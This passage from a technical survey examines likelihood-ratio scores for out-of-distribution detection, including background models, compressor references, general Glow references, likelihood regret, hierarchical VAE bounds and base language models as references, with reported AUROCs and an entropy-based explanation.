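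Such agreement can only be approximate, because the perturbation alters the background as well. In the DNA table, positions unrelated to the GA pattern still contribute −0.125 or 0.059 each to the ratio. Changing 50 of the A and T bases in a 250-base fragment to G and C, while leaving the pattern intact, lowers the fragment's log-likelihood under the target model by 42.4 nats and its ratio by 9.2. The subtraction therefore removes nearly four fifths of the effect of base composition.

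The remainder can be larger in images. If the target model is practically certain that the next pixel in the margin is black, and $\mu = 0.3$, a background model that has learned the perturbed data perfectly gives black a probability of only about 0.70, because the pixel may have been replaced at random. Each black pixel then adds 0.355 nats to the ratio, and 100 of them add 35.5. Handwritten digits leave more of the frame black than clothes do, so the remainder raises the ratio more for the out-of-distribution digits than for the in-distribution clothes. The object pixels must outweigh this difference for the clothes to receive the higher ratio.

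Seldon's re-implementation of the method, in the documentation of its outlier-detection software, shows the same imperfection. It trains both models on FashionMNIST and draws samples from each. The background model's samples contain visible noise, so it models noisy backgrounds rather than clean ones. Both models still give background pixels high probability, so most of the background's effect cancels in the ratio. On a rescaled image, the two models' probabilities for the background may not match even this closely, because neither model was trained on the resulting pixel values.

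The assumption about peakedness is the easiest to accept. Random replacements blur any regular pattern, so $r$ spreads its probability more widely than $p$ at the positions where the pattern matters. As a result, $p$ assigns more probability than $r$ to inputs that follow the pattern and less to the others, as with the values 0.560 and −0.693 in the table. This helps only if foreign inputs break the pattern. A foreign species in which C also follows GA would score the same 0.560. Unusual ID inputs, meanwhile, get low ratios. Ren and colleagues found striped dresses and sandals with high straps among the FashionMNIST images with the lowest ratios, while plain shirts and bags had the highest.

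### Results on bacterial DNA

Ren and colleagues developed the method for genomics, where out-of-distribution inputs are common. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria not yet identified. Their benchmark splits bacteria by date of discovery. Ten genera known before 2011, including *Salmonella* and *Escherichia*, are in-distribution. The out-of-distribution examples are 60 genera discovered between 2011 and 2016, used for tuning, and another 60 discovered later, used for the final test. All inputs are fragments of 250 bases, a typical length for sequencing machines.

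The target model is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one element at a time. It predicted the next base correctly 45% of the time on ID data. Thresholding its likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.626, so the likelihood hardly separated ID from OOD sequences. The image models, by contrast, assigned clearly higher likelihoods to OOD inputs.

The reason was GC-content, the percentage of bases in a fragment that are G or C. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and strongly affected the likelihood. GC-content was a confounder because a foreign fragment rich in G and C could receive a high likelihood without containing any pattern specific to the ten familiar genera.

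The ratio raised the AUROC to 0.732, or to 0.755 with weight decay, and was roughly independent of GC-content. The best competitors, a modified version of the classifier-based detector ODIN and an ensemble of 20 classifiers, reached 0.697 and 0.695. The gain is moderate, and the ratio still ranks about a quarter of all pairs of one familiar and one foreign fragment in the wrong order.

Detection was also better for foreign genera more distantly related to the familiar ones. Across the 60 test genera, the correlation between genetic distance and AUROC was 0.570. *Moorea*, a fairly distant genus, had an AUROC of 0.904, while *Lelliottia*, one of the nearest, had 0.535, hardly better than chance. This would be expected if close relatives share the patterns to which the target model gives high probability. The ensemble of classifiers reached 0.866 on *Lelliottia*, so its fragments could be told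 apart from familiar ones.

### Results on images

For images, Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++, an improved version of PixelCNN. They trained ten pairs of models and averaged the AUROCs.

| Trained on | Foreign images | Likelihood | Ratio | Ratio with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 |

On both pairs, the ratio turned a badly reversed ranking into a mostly correct one. Maps of the individual terms supported the explanation for clothes and digits. The black background dominated the likelihood, which had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels in an image, while the pixels of the garment or digit stood out in the ratio. The ratios clustered around zero for digits and were mostly positive for clothes, so what remained of the black pixels' contribution was evidently too small to prevent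 the ratio from separating them.

Against SVHN, several classifier-based detectors did about as well as the ratio. An ensemble of 20 classifiers reached 0.946, and the highest class probability from a single classifier gave 0.910. Unlike the ratio, these methods need class labels.

The ratio also varied more between training runs, with a standard error of 0.032 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.003 for plain likelihood. When Ren and colleagues mapped all input pixel values to the range from −1 to 1 and trained for longer, the AUROC on FashionMNIST against MNIST fell from 0.994 to 0.936. The mapping was the same for every image, so the drop reflects how well the networks trained and doesn't test the effect of contrast.

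### Choosing the replacement rate

The replacement rate $\mu$ must be high enough that $r$ differs from $p$, since otherwise the subtraction cancels almost everything, but low enough that $r$ still learns something useful about the background.

To choose $\mu$, Ren and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the highest AUROC on a validation set of OOD inputs. This set always differed from the final test set. For the genomes, it consisted of the genera discovered between 2011 and 2016. For FashionMNIST it was the notMNIST letters, and for CIFAR-10 it was CIFAR-10 with the colour removed. They usually chose $\mu = 0.3$ for FashionMNIST and $\mu = 0.1$ for CIFAR-10.

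They also tested tuning without real OOD data, using slightly perturbed ID inputs in its place. For the genomes, they changed 10% of the bases, because bacteria of the same family share about 90% of their sequence on average. This led to the same settings as tuning with real OOD genera. For FashionMNIST, they changed 2% of the pixels, and the settings differed from those chosen with real OOD data. The table gives the AUROC on each validation set with weight decay at $\lambda = 100$.

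| Validation set for FashionMNIST | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| notMNIST letters | 0.414 | 0.777 | 0.798 |
| Clothes with 2% of pixels replaced | 0.989 | 0.851 | 0.857 |

Tuning on the perturbed clothing images selects $\mu = 0.1$. With that setting, the detector still reached an AUROC of 0.958 in the final test against MNIST, and Ren and colleagues conclude that the method is easy to tune. But against the NotMNIST letters, the same setting gives 0.414, which is worse than chance. Someone who had no out-of-distribution images would have chosen this setting without any warning that the detector fails on letters.

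Ren and colleagues call their method "completely unsupervised", in contrast to classifiers that need labels. The description fits the training, which uses neither class labels nor foreign inputs, but not the choice of $\mu$ in the main image experiments, which used examples of foreign inputs. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, object to this and list the score among methods that use prior knowledge of OOD data. They add that the random replacements also reflect knowledge of what confounds the likelihood. Their own score, which compares two likelihood bounds from a single VAE, partly shares this problem, because it has a setting $k$ and they report the value of $k$ with the highest AUROC for each foreign dataset.

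Removing the colour from CIFAR-10 images leaves their classes unchanged, so the grey validation images are in-distribution by Ren and colleagues' own class-based definition. Tuning on them favours detectors that react to a change in pixel statistics even though the objects stay the same, which is nearly the opposite of the method's stated purpose. SVHN is still a fair test on unseen data, since the tuning used no house numbers. But the chosen $\mu$ may work partly because grey images differ from colour photographs in some of the same ways that house numbers do.

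### Later runs with VAEs and flows

The good image results come from one model family. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, repeated the experiment with VAEs. They tried the same three values of $\mu$, chose 0.3 for FashionMNIST and 0.2 for CIFAR-10, and used weight decay for the background model. They made no changes to the test images other than to their format.

| VAE trained on | Foreign images | Likelihood | Ratio |
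|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.201 | 0.924 |
| FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 0.943 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST | SVHN | 0.999 | 0.785 |
| FashionMNIST | Constant | 0.928 | 0.775 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.193 | 0.265 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.008 | 0.792 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.465 | 0.447 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 0.258 | 0.470 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.936 |
| SVHN | Constant | 0.213 | 0.136 |

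The ratio again worked well on clothes and digits, but on CIFAR-10 against SVHN its AUROC was 0.265 instead of 0.931. It also did worse than plain likelihood on some easy cases, such as separating SVHN from FashionMNIST, where the AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.785.

Constant images are an especially direct test of the argument because they contain only background, so their ratio should be close to zero and below that of ordinary images. But with the VAE trained on SVHN, a constant image had a higher ratio than a house number in about 86% of pairs. The arithmetic for black pixels suggests that this happens because a background model has to reserve some probability for random replacements. Each perfectly predictable pixel can therefore add a little to the ratio, and every pixel in a constant image is predictable.

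Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the VAE's bottleneck. PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from the actual values of earlier pixels, but their VAE passes the whole image through a code of 100 numbers, which loses fine detail and smooths out the background. The target and background models then differ less on individual pixels, and the ratio relies on those differences.

They also observe that likelihoods differ less between datasets under a VAE. SVHN took 0.49 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 under their VAE, compared with 1.18 fewer under PixelCNN and 1.40 fewer under Glow. For clothes and digits, where the ratio worked, the VAE's gap of 1.02 was close to that of the other models. This pattern is consistent with the small gap causing the failure, but a small gap in the wrong direction ought to be easier to correct than a large one. The small gap looks more like another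 effect of the lost detail than a separate cause.

VAEs also introduce an error that PixelCNN++ avoids, because the difference between two VAE lower bounds can be higher or lower than the true log-likelihood ratio. If the bound is looser for the background model than for the target model, the estimated ratio is too high, and the size of the error can vary from image to image. No controlled experiment supports any of these explanations, because the two studies differ in network size, $\mu$ and weight decay as well as in model family.

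Havtorn and colleagues (2021) list the same AUROCs for the ratio on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 0.930 with PixelCNN and 0.265 with a VAE. They copied these values from the two earlier papers rather than running the experiments again.

Ren and colleagues (2019) tested only autoregressive models, so their paper provides no evidence for flows. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless credit the score with good results on Glow, a flow model. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, also count the ratio among the methods that improve detection.

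One of their experiments suggests that the ratio may be harder to get right with a flow. They added faint Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only, and the AUROC of Glow's plain likelihood rose to nearly 1 once the standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, so a flow's likelihood is evidently very sensitive to noise. Yet the method requires a model trained on heavily damaged images to assign clean backgrounds about the same likelihood as a model trained on clean images. PixelCNN++ can come close by putting most of its probability on the expected pixel level and spreading the rest over the others. A flow would have to produce the same distribution by smoothly transforming a Gaussian, which is probably much harder to learn.

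## Compressors, broad image models and other references

To use a background model, researchers have to choose a perturbation and train the model on perturbed copies of the data. Others still subtract a reference score from the target model's log-likelihood, but they get that score from a file compressor, a general image model, or a second estimate from the target model itself. For text, the reference can be an existing language model.

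### File compressors

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues noticed that a model's likelihoods closely follow how well images compress. They ran Glow and PixelCNN++ models on twelve datasets, from single-colour squares to random noise, and compressed every image with a lossless format (PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF). The correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for those trained on FashionMNIST.

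These correlations pool all the datasets, so extremes such as constant images and noise probably account for much of their strength. Still, using compressed size alone leads to almost the same errors as using likelihood. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, its AUROC was 0.077, compared with 0.083 for Glow's likelihood.

In a separate experiment, Serrà and colleagues averaged the pixels of noise images over larger and larger blocks, until only one colour remained. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew, which they attributed to falling complexity. But averaging $n$ independent values also divides their variance by $n$, so the experiment doesn't separate complexity from variance.

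Two newer types of generative model have the same bias. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* found that a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, also assigns high likelihood to out-of-distribution images. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirmed the bias towards simple images in rectified flows, which carry noise to images along learned paths.

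A compressor can serve as a reference because code lengths correspond to probabilities. Suppose a lossless compressor turns image $x$ into a string of $\ell(x)$ bits, and no string is the beginning of another. By the Kraft inequality, the sum of $2^{-\ell(x)}$ over all images is then at most one. The compressor therefore implies a reference model $r(x) = 2^{-\ell(x)}$, up to a constant factor. The *input-complexity score* is

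$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - \ell(x) = -\big(\log_2 p(x) - \log_2 r(x)\big).$$

This is the likelihood-ratio score in bits with its sign reversed, so a high value counts as evidence that $x$ is OOD. Serrà and colleagues divide both terms by the number of pixel values, which does not change the ranking of images of the same size.

For example, suppose a CIFAR-10 model needs 10,600 bits for a photograph of a dog and 7,300 bits for a house number, which is close to Glow's averages. Suppose also that PNG needs 17,800 bits for the dog and 12,000 for the house number. The scores are

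- dog: 10,600 − 17,800 = −7,200 bits,
- house number: 7,300 − 12,000 = −4,700 bits.

After the correction, the house number has the more anomalous score, although it has the higher likelihood. The correction works because the house number takes 5,800 fewer bits than the other image under PNG, but only 3,300 fewer under the model.

Serrà and colleagues suggest zero as one possible cutoff, since a positive score means the compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the model does. In the example, this cutoff would flag neither image, because the model encodes both in far fewer bits than PNG does. Setting the cutoff from the scores of ID images avoids this problem.

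*What makes an image realistic?* (2024) interprets an image's compressed length as an approximation to its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the image. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A real compressor only gives an upper bound, which can be loose when the image has regularities that the format cannot exploit.

The table gives the original AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor.

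| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, complexity score | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
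| CIFAR-10, held out | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The last row should be 0.5, because held-out CIFAR-10 images are in-distribution. Glow's 0.618 probably reflects overfitting, since Serrà and colleagues took their in-distribution scores from the models' training images. This makes the other Glow results look somewhat better than they would in practice.

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with PNG and held-out ID images. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they got 0.754 with Glow and 0.823 with PixelCNN++. Serrà and colleagues had reported 0.787 for both models with PNG, so the two studies roughly agree. The higher values in the table are due more to FLIF than to the use of training images.

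The choice of compressor strongly affects the results. With Glow, JPEG2000 gave the best result on CIFAR-10 against SVHN (0.974), but on FashionMNIST against MNIST it was no better than chance (0.493), while FLIF reached 0.997. Serrà and colleagues call the score parameter-free, but Havtorn and colleagues object that no compressor is best for all out-of-distribution data and that choosing one builds in prior knowledge.

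The score can also spoil a detector that already works. In the tests by Schirrmeister and colleagues, a Glow trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.983 from likelihood alone, and subtracting the PNG length lowered it to 0.744. *Resultant* (2024) explains why. The subtraction changes the gap between the average OOD and ID scores by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\ell(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[\ell(x)],$$

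which is negative whenever the ID images are the simpler ones. The paper's own method therefore adds a penalty for images more complex than the training average.

The results with VAEs are mixed. Using PNG as the compressor, Xiao and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.912 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 0.032 against random noise. They explain that the VAE's likelihoods for photographs and noise differ too little to outweigh the difference in compressed size. However, they report that their VAE encodes the noise at 5.98 bits per dimension, which is impossible because uniform noise over 256 levels contains 8 bits per value and no valid model can average fewer. The figure may be in nats, which would make it 8.63 bits. This uncertainty makes their result on noise weak evidence against the score.

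The PNG version remains in use as a baseline, for instance in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026).

### A model of images in general

Schirrmeister and colleagues used a reference model with the same architecture as the target model but trained it on a much broader collection of images. They argue that convolutional networks learn much the same local regularities from any set of natural images. Glow models that they trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images ranked test images almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.96.

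Schirrmeister and colleagues also tested whether the objects in an image affect its likelihood. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. To a person, the result looks like the image that supplied the phases. Glow's likelihood for the combined image had a correlation above 0.8 with its likelihood for the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with its likelihood for the image that supplied the phases.

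The detector takes three steps:

1. Train a general model $r$ on a million images drawn at random from 80 Million Tiny Images.
2. Copy $r$ and continue training the copy on the ID data to obtain $p$.
3. Flag an image if $\log p(x) - \log r(x)$ is low.

The shared starting point speeds up training and makes the two models' errors more alike. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, it gave an AUROC about six points higher than training on CIFAR-100 alone for twice as long.

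The general Glow encodes CIFAR-10, the ID dataset, at 3.41 bits per dimension and the fine-tuned one at 3.36, a difference of only about 150 bits per image. The likelihood gap that causes the plain detector to fail on SVHN is more than twenty times larger, so the errors of the two models must cancel almost exactly.

Mixing architectures can prevent this cancellation. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.939 against SVHN with a general Glow as the reference, but 0.166 with a general PixelCNN++. Schirrmeister and colleagues explain that PixelCNN++ encodes CIFAR images much better than Glow does, while its advantage on SVHN is smaller. Subtracting its likelihood instead of Glow's therefore lowers the scores of CIFAR images more than those of SVHN images.

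The table compares references for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. All the results use held-out images, and the last column shows a score from a single Glow.

| Foreign images | Likelihood alone | PNG | General Glow | Last scale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.600 |
| LSUN (indoor and outdoor scenes) | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.828 |

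The general Glow was the best reference on all three datasets. It also avoided PNG's failure on simple in-distribution data. With a Glow trained on SVHN, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 rose from 0.983 to 1.000. With a model trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 remained close to chance, at 0.528.

### Test classes in the broad collection

A broad image collection used to train $r$ may contain the classes that the detector is tested on. If $r$ was trained on images of those classes, it gives them high likelihood, which lowers their ratio and makes them easier to flag. The test would then overstate how well the detector handles entirely new classes.

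CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images. Exact copies are unlikely to matter much, because a random million out of 80 million would include only about 125 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images. Similar images of the same classes are a more serious concern. Schirrmeister and colleagues report that removing the CIFAR images from the collection barely changed bits per dimension, but they give no AUROCs for the comparison.

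They argue that the reference should cover the whole domain, including the ID data. Collecting such images requires no labels, and one general model can serve many detectors. A general model may also help outside its own domain. They trained a model on one type of brain MRI scan and tested it on three others. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.533, and the ratio to the general photograph model reached 0.683. A reference trained on all four scan types, including the three OOD types, reached 0.783.

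In the MRI experiment, a reference trained on photographs helped even though photographs contain no brain scans, so the method does not depend entirely on having seen the foreign classes. But the reference that had seen the foreign scan types did another ten points better. Part of that gain may come from learning about MRI scans in general rather than about the foreign types, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

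Schirrmeister and colleagues also used the broad collection more directly. While training $p$, they added a penalty whenever it gave a general image too much likelihood compared with $r$:

$$L_o = -\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log r(x) - \log p(x)}{T}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $T$ scales down the large log-likelihoods. This raised the ratio's AUROC on SVHN to 0.986 and on CIFAR-100 to 0.845. But the likelihood of the retrained $p$ alone reached 0.955 and 0.849, so most of the improvement on plain likelihood came from training against general images. The overlap between the collection and the test classes matters even more here, because $p$ learns directly to reject images like those in the collection.

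### The last scale of a flow

A user without a suitable broad collection can take the score from parts of one Glow. The network processes an image at three scales. After each of the first two, it sets half of the numbers aside as part of the code and passes the rest on. The log-likelihood is then a sum of three contributions:

$$\log p(x) = c_1(x) + c_2(x) + c_3(x).$$

Each contribution contains the Gaussian log-density of the numbers that leave the network at that scale and the log-determinant of that scale's transformation. Schirrmeister and colleagues use only $c_3(x)$ as the score, and a low value means OOD. Since $c_3 = \log p(x) - (c_1 + c_2)$, the score is a likelihood ratio whose reference comes from the first two scales. It equals the model's log-density for the 768 numbers that enter the last scale.

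The first two scales mostly capture local texture. When Schirrmeister and colleagues exchanged the last-scale codes of a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image, the objects swapped while the fine detail stayed in place. The last-scale contributions from Glow models trained on different datasets had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood.

The last-scale score came close to the ratio on SVHN but did worse on CIFAR-100 and LSUN. Subtracting the last-scale contribution of a general Glow lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 0.929 to 0.836. This makes sense because the general model is mainly used to remove local texture, and the last scale contains little of it.

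### Refitting a VAE to one image

The two VAE methods compare two lower bounds from the same model. For a VAE, the gap between the log-likelihood and a bound is a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}(x; q) = \log p(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big).$$

Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the exact distribution of codes that could have produced $x$, and $q$ approximates it. If two bounds use the same decoder but different $q$, subtracting one from the other cancels $\log p(x)$.

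Xiao and colleagues call their score *likelihood regret*. They keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder by gradient steps until it gives the highest bound for one test image. The regret is the improvement:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x; \hat q) - \mathcal{L}(x; q),$$

where $q$ is the original encoder's output and $\hat q$ the refitted one. The encoder has had practice with ID images, so refitting should help them little. A foreign image should gain more, so a high regret means OOD.

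In practice, Xiao and colleagues estimate both terms with a tighter bound that averages over several sampled codes. With enough samples, both estimates would approach the same $\log p(x)$ and the regret would vanish. The score therefore measures how poorly the encoder handles an image and contains no separate information about the image's true likelihood under the model.

Likelihood regret reached an AUROC of 0.988 on FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.875 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. On the second pair, the ratio to a background model reached only 0.265 with a VAE. Likelihood regret also detected constant images (0.974) and noise (0.994). With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, it did less well on CelebA (0.714) and LSUN (0.691), whose textures resemble those of CIFAR-10.

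The decoder must stay fixed. When Xiao and colleagues refitted it too, the AUROC on SVHN fell to 0.195, because the network could then fit almost any single image. Refitting the encoder took less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as estimating the likelihood. Havtorn and colleagues object that the method needs a separate optimisation for every image, which rules out ordinary batch processing and becomes computationally demanding for large VAEs.

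### Two bounds from a hierarchical VAE

Havtorn and colleagues use a VAE with several layers of codes, $z_1$ to $z_L$. The lowest layer, $z_1$, is closest to the pixels and mostly describes edges and textures, while the upper layers describe the object. In the ordinary bound, the encoder infers every layer from the image. In the alternative bound $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$, it infers only the layers above $k$, and the model generates the lowest $k$ layers from what it learned in training.

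The score is $\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x)$, and a high value means OOD. For a familiar image, the upper layers predict the details fairly well, so the alternative bound $\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x)$ should be only slightly lower than $\mathcal{L}(x)$. The gap is larger for a handwritten digit under a model trained on clothes, because the model fills in details that belong to clothes. The table gives each bound in bits per dimension and the resulting average scores.

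| Trained on | Images | Ordinary bound | Bound, k = 1 | Bound, k = 2 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.579 | 0.056 | 0.159 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.317 | 0.601 | 0.881 | 0.284 | 0.564 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.74 | 17.8 | 54.3 | 14.1 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.62 | 10.2 | 64.0 | 7.6 | 61.4 |

Both values of $k$ put the average scores in the right order for clothes and digits, but only $k = 2$ does so for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The reported results use the best $k$ for each foreign dataset. For practical use, Havtorn and colleagues propose computing the score for every $k$ and taking the one that deviates most from its usual ID values, but they do not test this rule in their main results.

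The AUROC was 0.964 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, and using 250 samples to tighten the ordinary bound raised it to 0.984. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it was 0.811, or 0.891 with a larger, ten-layer model. Havtorn and colleagues warn that the score would probably fail if out-of-distribution images differed only in low-level statistics. *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs* (2025) studies how to divide the latent dimensions among the layers for OOD detection.

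### Base language models

Many language models are available both as a base model, trained on a huge collection of text, and as a version fine-tuned for one subject. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use the fine-tuned model as $p$ and the base model as $r$. Fine-tuning should raise the probability of text on that subject more than that of other text, so text with a low ratio is classed as OOD. They argue that the base model is a good reference because it covers nearly all human language.

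In an earlier test with the small model GPT-2, the ratio performed worse than another method. Zhang and colleagues got better results with the much larger Llama 2. The table shows AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter version, without any foreign text in training.

| In-distribution text | Foreign text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
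| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB (film reviews) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| SNIPS (spoken commands) | Commands of other types | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 (user requests) | Requests of other types | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| SMS messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The reversal on SST-2 is mostly due to text length. Log-likelihood is a sum over words, so the long discussion posts score lower than short sentences regardless of content. Log-likelihood averaged per word would have been a fairer baseline. The results on commands and requests are more informative because the in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts are more similar.

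The SMS result shows a limit of using the base model as the reference. Spammers misspell words to evade filters, so their messages are unlikely under the base model too, and dividing by its probability removes part of the evidence that they are out-of-distribution. Zhang and colleagues raised the AUROC to 1.000 by fine-tuning the reference on spam, but this requires knowing the out-of-distribution data in advance.

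Short questions were also difficult. With a model fine-tuned for mathematics, the ratio had an AUROC of only 0.130 at detecting general yes-or-no questions as out-of-distribution. Zhang and colleagues then had the fine-tuned model answer each question and computed the ratio on the answer, which raised the AUROC to 0.614. Conditioning the answer's ratio on the question raised it to 0.751. But the conditional ratio failed with a legal model, where its AUROC against questions about everyday physical tasks was 0.005, compared with 0.992 for the answer alone.

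*AP-OOD* (2026) detects out-of-distribution text by combining information from individual tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes.

### Data needs and costs

The AUROCs below are for CIFAR-10 against SVHN on held-out images. They come from different target models, so small differences between them mean little.

| Reference | Data beyond the ID set | Additional training | Work per input | AUROC |
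|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG compressor, with Glow | None | None | One likelihood and one compression | 0.754 |
| General Glow (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | A broad image collection | One general model, reusable; 2 to 8 days per training run on one graphics processor | Two likelihoods | 0.939 |
| First two scales of the same Glow | None | None | One pass | 0.929 |
| Refitted VAE (Xiao and colleagues) | None | None in advance | Two likelihood estimates and an optimisation | 0.875 |
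| Second bound of a hierarchical VAE (Havtorn and colleagues) | None for training; foreign images to choose k in the reported tests | None | Several passes, one fewer than the number of layers | 0.811 to 0.891 |
| Base language model (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) | None if a base model is available | None if a fine-tuned model exists | Two passes through large models, plus an answer for short questions | Text only |

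## What the ratio cancels and what rescaling changes

Likelihood ratios can correct the reversed ranking of CIFAR-10 and SVHN with references as different as PNG compression and a second Glow model. The entropy of the test data cancels out of the average of each score. Contrast still affects the scores, because changing an input's contrast also changes how well the model and the reference each fit it.

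### The entropy of the test data

Let $q$ be the distribution of the test inputs. Its entropy, $H(q) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x)]$, measures how spread out it is. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x) - \log p(x)]$ measures how badly the target model fits it, and is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same. Adding and subtracting $\log q(x)$ splits the average log-likelihood into these two quantities:

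$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) uses this identity to explain why simple foreign images get high likelihoods. In the one-dimensional example with a target model $N(0,1)$ and foreign data from $N(0, 0.01)$, the divergence from the model is 1.808 nats for the foreign data and zero for the familiar data. The entropy is −0.884 nats for the foreign data and 1.419 for the familiar data (the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative). This 2.303-nat difference in entropy is larger than the difference in divergence, so the foreign data have the higher average likelihood.

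Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that SVHN likewise has lower entropy than CIFAR-10 because its images are simpler. They report no experiments on this, partly because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

The identity concerns averages, while AUROC depends on individual pairs. Chebyshev's inequality connects the two. If foreign inputs have an average log-likelihood higher by $\Delta$, and $V$ is the sum of the variances of the two groups' log-likelihoods, then a random foreign input has a higher log-likelihood than a random familiar one with probability at least $1 - V/\Delta^2$. In the example, this bound is negative, and so useless, for a single number. For 100 independent numbers, $\Delta = 49.5$ and $V = 50$, so at least about 98% of pairs are in the wrong order.

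Applying the identity to the reference model as well and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x) - \log r(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The entropy of $q$ has cancelled. The average score is high when $p$ fits the test data much better than $r$ does. Measuring either divergence for real images requires knowing $H(q)$, but their difference is easy to measure. For the general and fine-tuned Glows of Schirrmeister and colleagues, this difference is 0.05 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 images.

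Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also argue that the average ratio should rank ID and foreign data correctly if $p$ is a good model of the ID data and $r$ fits the foreign data about as well as it fits the ID data, or better. A broad image model used as $r$ plausibly meets this condition when the foreign data are house numbers, but a reference trained on damaged copies of the ID data is not guaranteed to meet it.

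The derivation also assumes that the divergences are finite. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN share no images and $p$ is perfect, then $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is infinite for SVHN. Real models give SVHN finite likelihoods, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that estimation error is probably also part of the explanation. The identity does not apply directly to models that put all their probability on a surface of lower dimension than the image space. Such models can rank clothes above digits without any reference, and they think these two facts may be related.

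The ratio cancels the entropy of $q$, but not necessarily the other effects of rescaling. Both divergences contain $-H(q)$, so a change in how spread out $q$ is changes both of them. Suppose an experimenter scales the contrast of every foreign image by a factor $a$ about the image's own mean. This linear map multiplies $D-1$ directions by $a$ and leaves the direction of the mean alone, so the entropy changes by $(D-1)\log a$. At $a = 0.5$ and $D = 3{,}072$, the entropy falls by 3,071 bits, which cancel exactly in the ratio. The change in $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]$ minus the change in $\mathbb{E}_q[\log r(x)]$ remains, and this difference is zero only if both models respond to the lower contrast in the same way.

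### New units and altered inputs

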